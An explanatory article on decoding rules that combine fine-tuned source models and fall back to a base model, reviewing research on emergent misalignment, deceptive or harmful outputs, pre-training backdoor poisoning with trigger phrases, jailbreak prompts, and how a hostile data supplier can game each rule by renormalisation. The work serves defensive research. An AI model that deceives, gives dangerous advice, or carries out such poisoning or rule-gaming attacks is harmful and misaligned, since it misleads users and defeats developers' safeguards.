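# Suppressing behaviours a base language model already has with decoding rules that fall back to it

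## Base models, decoding rules and behaviours a model already has

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding rule turns these probabilities into the distribution from which the software draws the next token. The simplest rule uses one model's probabilities unchanged. Other rules combine the predictions of several models. Some of these return to the probabilities of the base model, the model from which the others are all derived, when the others' predictions provide too little support for a change. A rule's fallback is whatever it outputs when its condition for following the other models fails.

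Interest in such rules comes mostly from worry about training data. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, often relies on outside suppliers, who may be careless or hostile. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proposes to fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each supplier's dataset and use agreement among the copies to decide which changes to keep. Below, a supplier of one dataset is called a "source", and the copy trained on that dataset is called a "source model". If only one source model has started to promote a product, for example, there is no common change to follow, so the rule keeps the base model's probabilities.

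Falling back to the base model protects against undesired outputs that a source adds, but not against those the base model produced before fine-tuning, because the fallback can produce them too.

### A three-token example

Narang and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, to which the base model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Sampling draws tokens at random in those proportions. One source model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, and another assigns 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. For every token, one source model's probability is higher than the base model's and the other's is lower. The base-relative minimum is a rule that changes a base probability only if all source models move it in the same direction, so here it outputs the base model's probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

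Whether that result is good depends on which token is unwanted. If it is b, the fallback reverses the first source model's increase from 0.30 to 0.92, but leaves b at its original 0.30, although the second source model had lowered it to 0.05. If it is c, the fallback restores the token to 0.60, although the first source model had almost eliminated it. Narang and colleagues use these numbers to show that the rise in b disappears; the return of c follows from the same arithmetic.

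Rules that do change the probabilities usually need one more step, called renormalisation. They give each token a raw score, and because these scores need not add up to one, they divide each by the total. This can raise the probability of tokens the rule left alone. If a rule halves the score of c from 0.60 to 0.30 and leaves a at 0.10 and b at 0.30, the scores sum to 0.70. After division, a rises to 0.14 and b to 0.43, while c also ends at 0.43.

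An undesired behaviour usually spans more than one token. The decoding rule runs again at each step, and every model involved receives the same prompt and the same text so far. Early tokens can determine much of what follows. For example, an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue into a refusal. A small change in the probability of a single token can therefore produce a large change in how often a behaviour appears in finished answers.

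### Which model counts as the base

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text, most of it from the public web. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests and usually to refuse harmful ones. Much of the literature uses "base model" to mean a model that has only been pre-trained. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) uses the term this way for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model without instruction tuning.

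Other authors use "base model" more loosely. In their experiment on unsafe medical advice, Narang and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, and call it the base. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, do the same with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe shifts "from the base model" and define that model as the instruction-tuned model before their own fine-tuning.

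Here, "base model" is a relative term for the model from which fine-tuning starts and to which a decoding rule falls back. This model may already be instruction-tuned, in which case falling back to it restores its refusals. A purely pre-trained model has not yet been trained to refuse, so a good result with an instruction-tuned base is weak evidence that the same rule would work with a pre-trained one.

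### Measuring a base rate

The base rate of a behaviour is how often the base model shows it on a fixed set of prompts. To measure it, researchers sample several answers to each prompt and have a judge, now usually another language model, score them. Masud and Parvez asked each model eight questions, sampling 100 answers per question. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, the absence of harmful intent or advice) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

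Domingues and colleagues built a much larger test set, EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They drew ten answers to each free-form prompt and used two judges from different model families. How they count refusals depends on the behaviour, and this can change the rate considerably. They include refusals in the denominator for dangerous content, where refusing is the desired outcome, but exclude them for deception, where the judge compares each answer with a reference and a refusal gives it nothing to compare. If 40 of 100 coherent answers are refusals and 15 are bad, the rate is 15% with refusals included and 25% with them excluded.

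EMERGE then reports the change that fine-tuning caused as a share of the room left above the base rate. With r for the rate before fine-tuning and r′ for the rate after it, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the worst possible rate, and a negative score means improvement. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% after, the score is 0.5.

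This is a sensible way to measure the effect of fine-tuning but a poor way to judge whether a model's output is acceptable. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score of the eight models in the study, 0.001. Fine-tuning barely changed its overall rate of misaligned answers, from 0.135 to 0.137, but about one answer in seven was still misaligned. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only some of the model's components, had little effect on this architecture. Base rates of deception were higher, from 0.46 to 0.70 across the models. Given that range, Gemma-4-31B's deception score of 0.425 implies a final rate between about 0.69 and 0.83. At least two thirds of that deception was there before fine-tuning, and would remain even under a rule that returned perfectly to the base model.

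Narang and colleagues also measure behaviour relative to the base model in one of their experiments. They train source models to name pandas or eagles as favourite animals, then report the "positive excess" of each animal's rate over the base rate. Any rate at or below the base rate scores zero. This suits their question, which concerns what the sources introduced. However, a score of zero is possible at any base rate, so it does not show that the behaviour is absent.

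A measured base rate of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Masud and Parvez found no misaligned answers among the 800 they drew from the model before fine-tuning. If the answers had been independent, a true rate of nearly 0.4% would still have produced no misaligned answers about one time in twenty. But they sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, so the result is very weak evidence about the rate on other questions.

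### Four situations

With base rates in hand, it is possible to separate situations that the word "misbehaviour" runs together.

The base model may already show the behaviour often, as with deception on the EMERGE items. In that case, falling back to the base model often reproduces the behaviour, and only a rule that can push a token below its base probability will help.

A base model may show the behaviour only rarely or in a narrow area. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few specific failings, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made this failing more frequent. In such a case, the behaviour counts as existing up to the base model's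 rate and as introduced above it. A fallback to the base model can remove only the introduced part.

In the third situation, the base model shows the behaviour only under certain prompts. Its rate on an ordinary test set may be close to zero, while a particular phrase or a request to play a particular character reliably triggers it. The measured base rate always depends on the set of prompts used, which may not include the ones that trigger the behaviour.

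Finally, the behaviour may come from fine-tuning alone, as far as anyone can measure. In Masud and Parvez's experiment, training on bad medical advice raised the misalignment rate of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 0 to 8.6%, or 69 of 800 answers. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 14.9%, because the answers came from only eight questions. Consensus rules are best suited to this case, provided the behaviour does not appear in too many of the source models at once.

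Much of the evidence on introduced behaviours comes from two phenomena. One is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. According to Domingues and colleagues, Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code, after which the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Masud and Parvez reproduced a version of this, since their eight questions were not medical.

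Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that has no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same starting model on the numbers. The second copy then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. The trait did not transfer when the two models had different starting points, so the effect is a hazard to expect where all models descend from one base. It is less clear what the second copy learns. A reader who repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano found that the fine-tuned model also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal in 1.05% of cases, against less than 0.0005% for the parent model. The reader could not tell whether the model had acquired a new preference or had only become more likely to output the word "owl". A decoding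 rule acts on token probabilities, so it would encounter the higher probability of "owl" in either case.

### Does harmful output return from the base, or is it new?

Existing behaviour would be harder to distinguish from introduced behaviour if fine-tuning mainly uncovered what the base model already did. Giordani argues for something close to this in the case of emergent misalignment. He claims that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the effect of instruction tuning and lets the pre-trained model's tendencies return, rather than teaching the model malice.

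He compared the pre-trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its instruction-tuned version, and a misaligned version that others had made by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned one on insecure code. He first took a harmful answer from the original emergent misalignment work, in which the assistant wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it, and computed the log-probability each model assigned to it. This is the sum of the logarithms of each token's probability, so a more negative value means a less likely text. The values were similar and fairly high for the pre-trained and misaligned models, and much lower for the instruction-tuned model. The most likely next words after "I wish I could" showed the same pattern. The instruction-tuned model concentrated its probability on words like "help" and "provide", while the other two spread theirs more widely and included "control" and "erase".

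One answer proves little, and Giordani repeated the calculation on nine datasets with 400 examples each. A selection of the averages follows.

| Text scored | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers (Truthful QA) | −43.06 | −77.49 | −33.92 |
| Ordinary helpful answers (Alpaca) | −95.26 | −123.90 | −81.89 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (Toxic) | −171.16 | −235.32 | −164.65 |
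| Insulting or prejudiced answers (Implicit Toxic) | −115.21 | −187.11 | −100.85 |
| Insecure code | −49.73 | −105.37 | −18.27 |

On harmful texts, the misaligned model's log-probabilities are close to the pre-trained model's and far from the instruction-tuned model's, as Giordani predicted. But the harmless texts show the same pattern. The instruction-tuned model's log-probability was 80% more negative than the pre-trained model's on truthful answers and 37% more negative on compliance with harmful requests. Giordani reports this himself and finds no significant difference between aligned and misaligned datasets. The instruction-tuned model also had the narrowest distributions throughout, so instruction tuning plausibly concentrates probability on the model's own phrasing and makes almost any text written by someone else less likely. Fine-tuning on insecure code would then weaken this effect,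 moving the model back towards the base model's style without necessarily bringing back harmful intent.

His other evidence concerns the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. He took the average difference between the instruction-tuned and the pre-trained model's activations on insecure code as an "alignment direction" and measured how far along it each model lay. The misaligned model stayed close to the instruction-tuned one in the early layers and drifted towards the pre-trained one from about the thirtieth layer on. Again the pattern was much the same on harmless text. The test also measures only which of the two models the misaligned one is nearer to along this direction, not changes at right angles to it, so it would have missed anything fine-tuning created that neither of the other models had.

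Giordani's comparisons use text fixed in advance, so they don't measure how often the pre-trained model would produce such answers unprompted. Sampling answers from the model and counting how many are of this kind would measure that. The frequency matters because a decoding rule would give users such answers at that rate when it falls back to the pre-trained model.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into separate features, many of which a person can interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. They recorded the activity of about 2.1 million features on test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen. They then steered with each of the top thousand by adding it to the activations. Ten features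 stood out, and the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, activates in ordinary text on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

Steering is stronger evidence than resemblance because the experimenter changes one thing and observes how the behaviour changes. It supports the view that fine-tuning amplifies specific features, but it does not show that those features are new. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training text because they expected the relevant representations to form during pre-training. They suggest that the model learns a range of characters at that stage, including malicious ones that become more prominent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment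 with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Features connected with jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features connected with safety and with being an assistant fell. They also searched a million web documents from an open pre-training corpus for the origin of the features that mattered, and retrieved stories about villains and domination. The rise fits Wang and colleagues' account, and the fall in safety features fits Giordani's.

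Both camps think emergent misalignment draws on what a model learned in pre-training, but they disagree about whether the base model already behaves this way. The evidence leans against the view that fine-tuning simply returns a model to its base behaviour. If emergent misalignment were only the loss of safety training, a model that never had any should be broadly misaligned from the start. The version of GPT-4o without refusal training was not, as its 7% misalignment came from a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. However, this model had gone through other post-training, so it is not the pre-trained model that Giordani has in mind. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers, instead of training on example answers, the models without safety training became substantially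 more misaligned than the others, so the starting point evidently matters under some methods.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) altered the pre-training of four models, some of which showed much lower misalignment rates before any narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on three datasets of bad advice then misaligned all four to a comparable degree. If the models had merely fallen back to their earlier tendencies, those that began with lower rates should have ended with lower rates. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares scores question by question and finds mixed evidence. The misaligned models' scores usually differed statistically from the pre-trained model's, but there were some signs of a positive correlation, and the pre-trained model's activations on a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. The base model seems to influence which questions elicit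 misbehaviour more than how much misbehaviour there is.

The effect that all of these accounts are meant to explain may be less stable than they assume. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first appeared to cure misaligned models almost at once, which would fit a shallow change, but the speed of the cure depended largely on a difference in response length between the datasets. Once the experimenters had evened out the lengths, further fine-tuning could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. The paper concludes that some of the observed misalignment may reflect artefacts of the datasets and the evaluation. Domingues and colleagues describe the explanations as contested and note that each rests on its own mix of data, models and training set-ups, so none has been fairly tested against the others.

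If Giordani is right, a decoding rule is dangerous when it falls back to a *pre-trained* base, because he locates the harmful tendencies there. Falling back to the instruction-tuned model would undo the damage on both his account and the rival one. Neither theory removes the need to measure how the particular base behaves on the particular prompts.

### A contaminated base

The base model may itself have unwanted behaviours that someone planted, because pre-training data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this data an attacker would need to control. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a snippet of normal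 text, a trigger phrase, and then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), estimated that an attacker could reach up to 0.27% of a pre-training dataset through Wikipedia alone, well over a thousand times that share. The results warrant some caution because gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and to detect, and the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment that planted a switch from English to German, further training on clean data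 slowly weakened the backdoor.

The poisoned models wrote normally when the trigger was missing, so an ordinary measurement of the base rate would not have detected the backdoor. If a decoding rule falls back to a poisoned base model, its source models also start with the backdoor, because each begins as a copy of the base. Unless fine-tuning removes it, the source models will agree on the planted behaviour, and where they disagree the rule falls back to the base, which also has it.

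### Two adversaries

Two kinds of attacker come up repeatedly in what follows, and a rule can hold against one while giving way to the other.

The first attacker corrupts a training source. Narang and colleagues allow this attacker to alter every example in the dataset it supplies, and to know the task, the base model and the capability the developer wants. Their defence assumes that the developer knows which examples came from which source, and that more sources teach the wanted capability than any single unwanted behaviour. They acknowledge that one actor posing as several suppliers breaks the second assumption, and they did not test sources that adapt their data to a known decoding rule. Souly and colleagues studied attacks on both pre-training and fine-tuning data, and found in both cases that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. An attacker who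 reaches the pre-training data is in a stronger position, because the resulting behaviour is in the base model, where comparing sources cannot reveal it.

The second adversary writes the prompt, and looks for a context in which the base model already gives an undesired output, without changing the training data or the model's weights. Wang and colleagues observed that their toxic persona feature is strongly active on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, particularly those that ask the model to take on a character. Prompting alone can therefore bring out some of what narrow fine-tuning amplifies. A low rate of undesired outputs on ordinary prompts gives limited protection against this attacker, who chooses the prompts. The two adversaries can also work together, with one planting a trigger in the training data and the other including it in a prompt.

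## How consensus rules keep, drop or restore a token

Narang and colleagues designed their rules for a developer who wants to teach a model one capability and has several datasets for it, each from a different source. The source models stay separate, so the software has to run all of them for every token, which takes a lot of computation. In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, users receive the text the rule generates. The October revision adds a stage in which the developer uses the rule to write new answers to training prompts and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on them. This copy, the student, then answers users alone. The extra stage is unlikely to remove an existing behaviour, because wherever the rule returns the base model's probabilities, the student trains on text the base model could have written.

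### What the sources must have in common

The method assumes that the developer can trace each example to its source, and that more sources teach the wanted capability, or benefit, than teach any single unwanted behaviour, or cost. If $S_b$ is the set of sources that teach the benefit $b$, and $S_c$ the set that teach a cost $c$, this means

$$\max_c |S_c| < |S_b|.$$

Suppose that six sources all teach a model to classify customers' requests. Two of them also teach it to give dangerous medical advice, and three others teach it to praise a product. Five of the six sources are flawed, but the assumption still holds, because at most three sources share the same flaw and all six teach the classification task.

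The number of sources that teach a capability may not match the number of their models that favour a given token. Two sources may teach the same capability in different words, so their models raise the probabilities of different tokens.

In this scheme, a source supports a behaviour if training on its data raises the behaviour's rate above the base model's. If no source does this for an existing behaviour, the behaviour has no supporters, and the assumption holds however often the base model shows it. But the assumption can hold even if no source makes the behaviour rarer. To remove the behaviour, a developer would have to treat its replacement, such as refusing a dangerous request, as the benefit and find enough sources that teach that replacement.

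### Why averaging gives no model a veto

A more conventional defence would be to train a single student on all the data and penalise it for straying too far from any of the source models. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so the penalty depends on whether the student's distribution comes first or second.

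Narang and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives the distribution that minimises this penalty when there are two source models, with distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the developer minimises $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,p_1)+\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,p_2)$, the best student distribution $s$ is the renormalised geometric mean,

$$s(v)=\frac{\sqrt{p_1(v)\,p_2(v)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_u\sqrt{p_1(u)\,p_2(u)}.$$

The proof rewrites the penalty as twice the KL divergence from $s$ to this distribution, plus a constant. The divergence cannot be negative and is zero only when $s$ equals this distribution, so that is where the penalty is lowest. If the developer instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,s)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,s)$, the best student distribution is the ordinary average, $\tfrac12(p_1(v)+p_2(v))$.

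The result has a precedent in work on combining the opinions of human experts. Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, showed that the two directions of the divergence make these two kinds of average optimal. For the ordinary average, *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), a paper on training from human feedback, gives a version with any number of models. With weights $\beta_i$ that sum to one and the weighted average $\bar p=\sum_i\beta_i p_i$,

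$$\sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,s)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,s)+H(\bar p)-\sum_i\beta_i H(p_i),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Only the first term on the right contains $s$, and it reaches zero when $s=\bar p$.

With either average, one source model's change to a token's probability still affects the result when another model keeps the base value. Suppose one of two source models raises the probability by a factor of $1+\delta$ and the other keeps it at the base model's value. The ordinary average raises it by a factor of $1+\delta/2$, and the geometric mean by at least $\sqrt{1+\delta}$. If the first model doubles the probability, the result is 1.5 times the base probability under the ordinary average and at least 1.41 times under the geometric mean. Adding sources that keep the base value shrinks the increase under the ordinary average, to a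 factor of $1+\delta/m$ with $m$ sources, but never removes it.

The lemma concerns the penalty alone. In practice, the student also trains on the pooled examples, which may counteract a particular increase but may also contain the poison. The lemma therefore shows that the penalty cannot guarantee removal, not that every student trained this way will misbehave.

The same formulas apply when a source model lowers a token's probability, which is the more important case for existing behaviours. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.30. If one source model keeps that probability and the other cuts it to 0.0003, the ordinary average is still 0.15, but the geometric mean is less than 0.01 before renormalisation. Under the geometric mean, one source model can therefore almost remove a token by pushing its probability towards zero, although leaving the probability unchanged does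 not stop the other model from raising the combined value.

### The minimum rule

The minimum rule replaces averaging with the strictest form of agreement. For each token in the vocabulary, it takes the lowest probability that any source model assigns, and then renormalises:

$$\pi_{\min}(v)=\frac{\min_i p_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i p_i(u)}.$$

A token gets a high raw score only if every source model assigns it a high probability. If five source models assign a product name a probability of 0.40 and the sixth assigns it 0.001, the name's raw score is 0.001.

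The base model does not appear in this formula, so the rule does not strictly fall back to it. The base still matters indirectly, because every source model starts as a copy of it. If none of the datasets has changed how the models respond to a certain prompt, their probabilities all equal the base model's, and so does their minimum. The minimum rule therefore keeps the base model's existing behaviour on that prompt.

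### The base-relative minimum

The base-relative minimum compares changes. Let $p_0(v)$ be the base model's probability for a token, and let $\Delta_i(v)=p_i(v)-p_0(v)$ be the change that fine-tuning on source $i$ produced. The raw score is

$$s(v)=\begin{cases}p_0(v)+\min_i\Delta_i(v) & \text{if every change is positive,}\\ p_0(v)+\max_i\Delta_i(v) & \text{if every change is negative,}\\ p_0(v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

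When all the changes are negative, the rule applies the largest, which is the one closest to zero. So whether the source models agree on an increase or a decrease, the rule applies the smallest change that any of them makes. It then renormalises the distribution.

A simpler description follows from the definition. Write $L$ for the lowest probability that any source model gives the token and $H$ for the highest. If every source model raises the token, adding the smallest increase to the base probability gives $L$. If every source model lowers it, subtracting the smallest decrease gives $H$. In all other cases the base probability lies between $L$ and $H$, and the rule keeps it. The raw score is therefore always the middle one of three numbers:

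$$s(v)=\operatorname{median}\bigl(L(v),\,p_0(v),\,H(v)\bigr).$$

The raw score is the number closest to the base probability within the range of the source models' probabilities. If the base probability is within that range, the raw score equals it.

This form also shows that the October version gives the same raw scores whether one measures changes in the probabilities or in their logarithms, because taking logarithms does not change which of three numbers is in the middle. Narang and colleagues use the logarithms in an experiment on classifying requests.

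With two source models, $L$ and $H$ are the two source probabilities, and the raw score is the median of those and the base probability. Narang and colleagues state this two-source form and compare it to a distribution in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which gives each complete output the median of the probabilities that all the models assign to it. If a majority of the models are safe, that distribution's probability of producing an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities of doing so, divided by a measure of how much the safe models overlap. If the three models are an unsafe base and two source models, the safe majority must be the two source models, so the guarantee applies only if both have lost the behaviour.

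The median of all the models and the base-relative minimum can differ when there are more than two source models. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and four source models give it 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.30. The median of all five numbers is 0.07, because three of the five models give the token less than 0.30. The base-relative minimum stays at 0.30 because one source model has not lowered the token's probability.

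### When an existing behaviour becomes less likely

Because the base-relative minimum takes a median, an unwanted token's raw score falls below its base probability only if every source model lowers it ($H<p_0$). Even then, the score falls only to $H$, the probability from the source model that lowers the token least. Under the minimum rule, the raw score is $L$, which is below the base probability if even one source model lowers the token.

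As an example, take a vocabulary of three tokens: one that starts an unwanted answer, one that starts a good answer, and one that stands for everything else. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The model trained on source 1 has learned to avoid the unwanted answer and gives them 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. The model trained on source 2, whose data is unrelated to the behaviour, still gives the base probabilities.

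The three numbers for the unwanted token are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.30, so their median is 0.30. For the good token they are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, with a median of 0.50, and for the remaining token all three are 0.20. The base-relative minimum therefore returns the base model's distribution, and the improvement from source 1 is lost. The minimum rule gives raw scores of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 0.75, gives the unwanted token a probability of about 0.07.

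Now suppose source 2 also discourages the behaviour, but less strongly, and its model gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. Both source models lower the unwanted token, so the base-relative minimum applies the weaker decrease and lowers the token to 0.20. The minimum rule lowers it to about 0.06. The table also includes the two averages from Lemma 1 for comparison.

| Rule | Unwanted token if only source 1 lowers it | Unwanted token if both sources lower it |
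|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Base-relative minimum | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary average | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Geometric mean | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Minimum rule | 0.07 | 0.06 |

In this example, the base-relative minimum is the weakest of the four rules at suppressing an existing behaviour, weaker even than a plain average. This is because it requires unanimity, which prevents a single source from removing a behaviour as well as from adding one.

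In the first case, source 2's data didn't cover the behaviour, and that was enough to keep the unwanted token at its base probability. Removal therefore gets harder as the number of sources grows. If each of six sources had an independent 80% chance of containing enough data to discourage the behaviour, all six would have enough only about 26% of the time.

However, there is no sharp threshold at the base probability. If the model from source 2 gave the unwanted token a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.30, the token's raw score would be 0.29. Small accidental shifts in a source model therefore make little difference to the output.

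It may not be enough for all the source models to suppress the unwanted token, because they also have to agree on what replaces it. Suppose the base model starts its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" with probability 0.60, and with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" with probability 0.20 each. Two source models both cut "Sure" to 0.10, but one moves the remaining 0.50 to "Sorry" and the other moves it to "Unfortunately". Under either consensus rule, the raw scores are 0.10 for "Sure" and 0.20 for each of the other two words. These sum to 0.50, so after renormalisation "Sure" has a probability of 0.20, twice what either source model gives it.

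A behaviour that spans several tokens creates another difficulty, because the source models may have learned to avoid it at different points. For example, an unwanted answer might require two choices in a row, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.30. One source model lowers the first probability to 0.2 and leaves the second at 0.5, which reduces the probability of the whole answer to 0.10. The other leaves the first at 0.6 and lowers the second to 0.1, which reduces it to 0.06.

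Both source models have made the answer much rarer, but they don't agree at either step, so the base-relative minimum returns the base probability both times and the answer stays at 0.30. If there is only one alternative at each step, the minimum rule reduces the answer to about 0.056. So measuring how often each source model shows a behaviour is not enough to predict how the base-relative minimum will affect it.

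### Two examples in which the rules trade places

Narang and colleagues give two examples to show that neither rule is always better. In both examples, the base model gives tokens a, b and c probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

In one example, the base model gives tokens a, b and c probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The first source model gives them 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and the second gives them 0.38, 0 and 0.62. Both source models raise a, but they move b and c in opposite directions. The minimum rule gives raw scores of 0.38, 0 and 0, so a has probability 1 after renormalisation. The base-relative minimum also raises a to 0.38, but it restores b and c to their base scores. The three scores sum to 1.28, so the final probabilities are about 0.30, 0.23 and 0.47. If a is the shared benefit, the minimum rule does better, because the base-relative minimum dilutes a by restoring b and c.

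The other example, from the introduction, is the one where the base-relative minimum returns the base distribution. The first source model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, and the second gives 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The minimum rule takes the lower probability for each token, giving 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, which normalise to about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. Narang and colleagues regard this as a failure of the rule. It leaves b, which only the first source promoted, tied for the most likely token, and it cuts the base model's preferred token from 0.60 to 0.23.

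The rules compare differently when the goal is to remove something the base model already does. In the first example, suppose c is an existing unwanted token that one source model has eliminated and the other has raised from 0.60 to 0.62. The minimum rule removes c completely, while the base-relative minimum leaves it at 0.47. That reduction comes only from renormalisation, because the raw score of c did not change. Renormalisation also lowers b from 0.30 to 0.23, although the source models did not agree on lowering it.

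In the second example, the minimum rule works well if the unwanted token is c, but not if it is b. The second source model cut b from 0.30 to 0.05, and the minimum rule used 0.05 as b's raw score. But b's final probability is 0.38, above its base probability, because the raw scores of the other tokens fell too. The removal condition therefore applies only to raw scores: under the minimum rule, a single source model can lower the raw score of an existing behaviour, and the behaviour can still become more likely.

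### Two readings of disagreement

In the July version, Narang and colleagues explain the contrast by how each rule handles disagreement between the source models. The minimum rule counts probability on which the models disagree as "negative evidence" and removes it. The base-relative minimum stays near the base when the models disagree, in effect treating the evidence for a change as insufficient. Narang and colleagues leave open whether the amount or pattern of agreement at a given step could show which policy to follow.

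By definition, the base-relative minimum makes a token less likely when all the source models do, as both did with the unwanted token above. They write in their discussion that the rule "cannot remove unwanted behavior that was already present in the base model" because it falls back to that model, which is slightly too strong. The claim is correct for any behaviour that at least one source model has not made less likely, which is probably the more common situation when nobody chose the datasets with that behaviour in mind.

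A remark in the October version shows that Narang and colleagues were not trying to remove behaviours the base model already has. In one experiment, the base model almost never named either of the animals that the source models had been prompted to favour. They call this a weaker test than recovering a measurable base preference, since a rule can match a base rate near zero just by never naming the animal. Recovering the base rate is a reasonable standard for a harmless preference for eagles, but for deception or dangerous advice, a rule could meet it perfectly and the output would still be harmful as often as the base model's.

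The minimum rule can also suppress existing behaviours that are wanted, because its calculation contains no information about which tokens are unwanted. Suppose the token with a base probability of 0.30 in the earlier example began a useful warning, such as advice to see a doctor, and source 1's model had learned to leave the warning out. The probabilities would be the same, so the minimum rule would cut the warning to 0.07, just as it cut the unwanted answer. The base-relative minimum would keep it at 0.30.

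## What a hostile source can do under each rule

Every source model in the examples so far was honest, although some had learned nothing about the behaviour in question. A hostile supplier who knows the decoding rule can choose training data to exploit it. The supplier may want to raise the probability of an unwanted token, to stop other sources from removing an unwanted token that the base model already produces, or to delete a wanted token, such as one that begins a safety warning. Narang and colleagues leave open which attack is strongest against each rule, but the rules are simple enough to work out much of the answer by arithmetic.

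### Three attacks on the same example

The earlier example has one token that starts an unwanted answer, one that starts a good answer, and one that stands for everything else. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and the honest source's model gives 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. Now suppose the other source is hostile.

| Attacker's aim | Hostile model's probabilities | Result under the minimum rule | Result under the base-relative minimum |
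|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the unwanted token | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Unwanted token at 0.71 | Unwanted token at 0.30 |
| Block removal by copying the base model | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | Unwanted token at 0.07 | Unwanted token at 0.30 |
| Delete the good token | 0.30, 0.01, 0.69 | Good token at 0.04 | Good token at 0.50 |

To raise the unwanted token's probability, the attacker trains a model that gives it 0.98 and gives each of the two alternatives 0.01. The minimum rule caps the unwanted token's raw score at the honest model's 0.05, but the attack still succeeds because the rule also takes the hostile model's 0.01 for each alternative. The raw scores sum to only 0.07, so normalizing them raises the unwanted token's probability to 0.05/0.07, or about 0.71. Under the base-relative minimum, no token moves away from its base probability in the same direction in both models, so all three keep their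 base probabilities.

How confident must the hostile model be for this renormalisation attack to work? Let $c$ be the lowest probability that any honest model gives the unwanted token, and let $a$ be the hostile model's probability for it, which is higher. The raw scores of all other tokens sum to at most $1-a$, so the unwanted token's final probability is at least

$$\frac{c}{c+1-a}.$$

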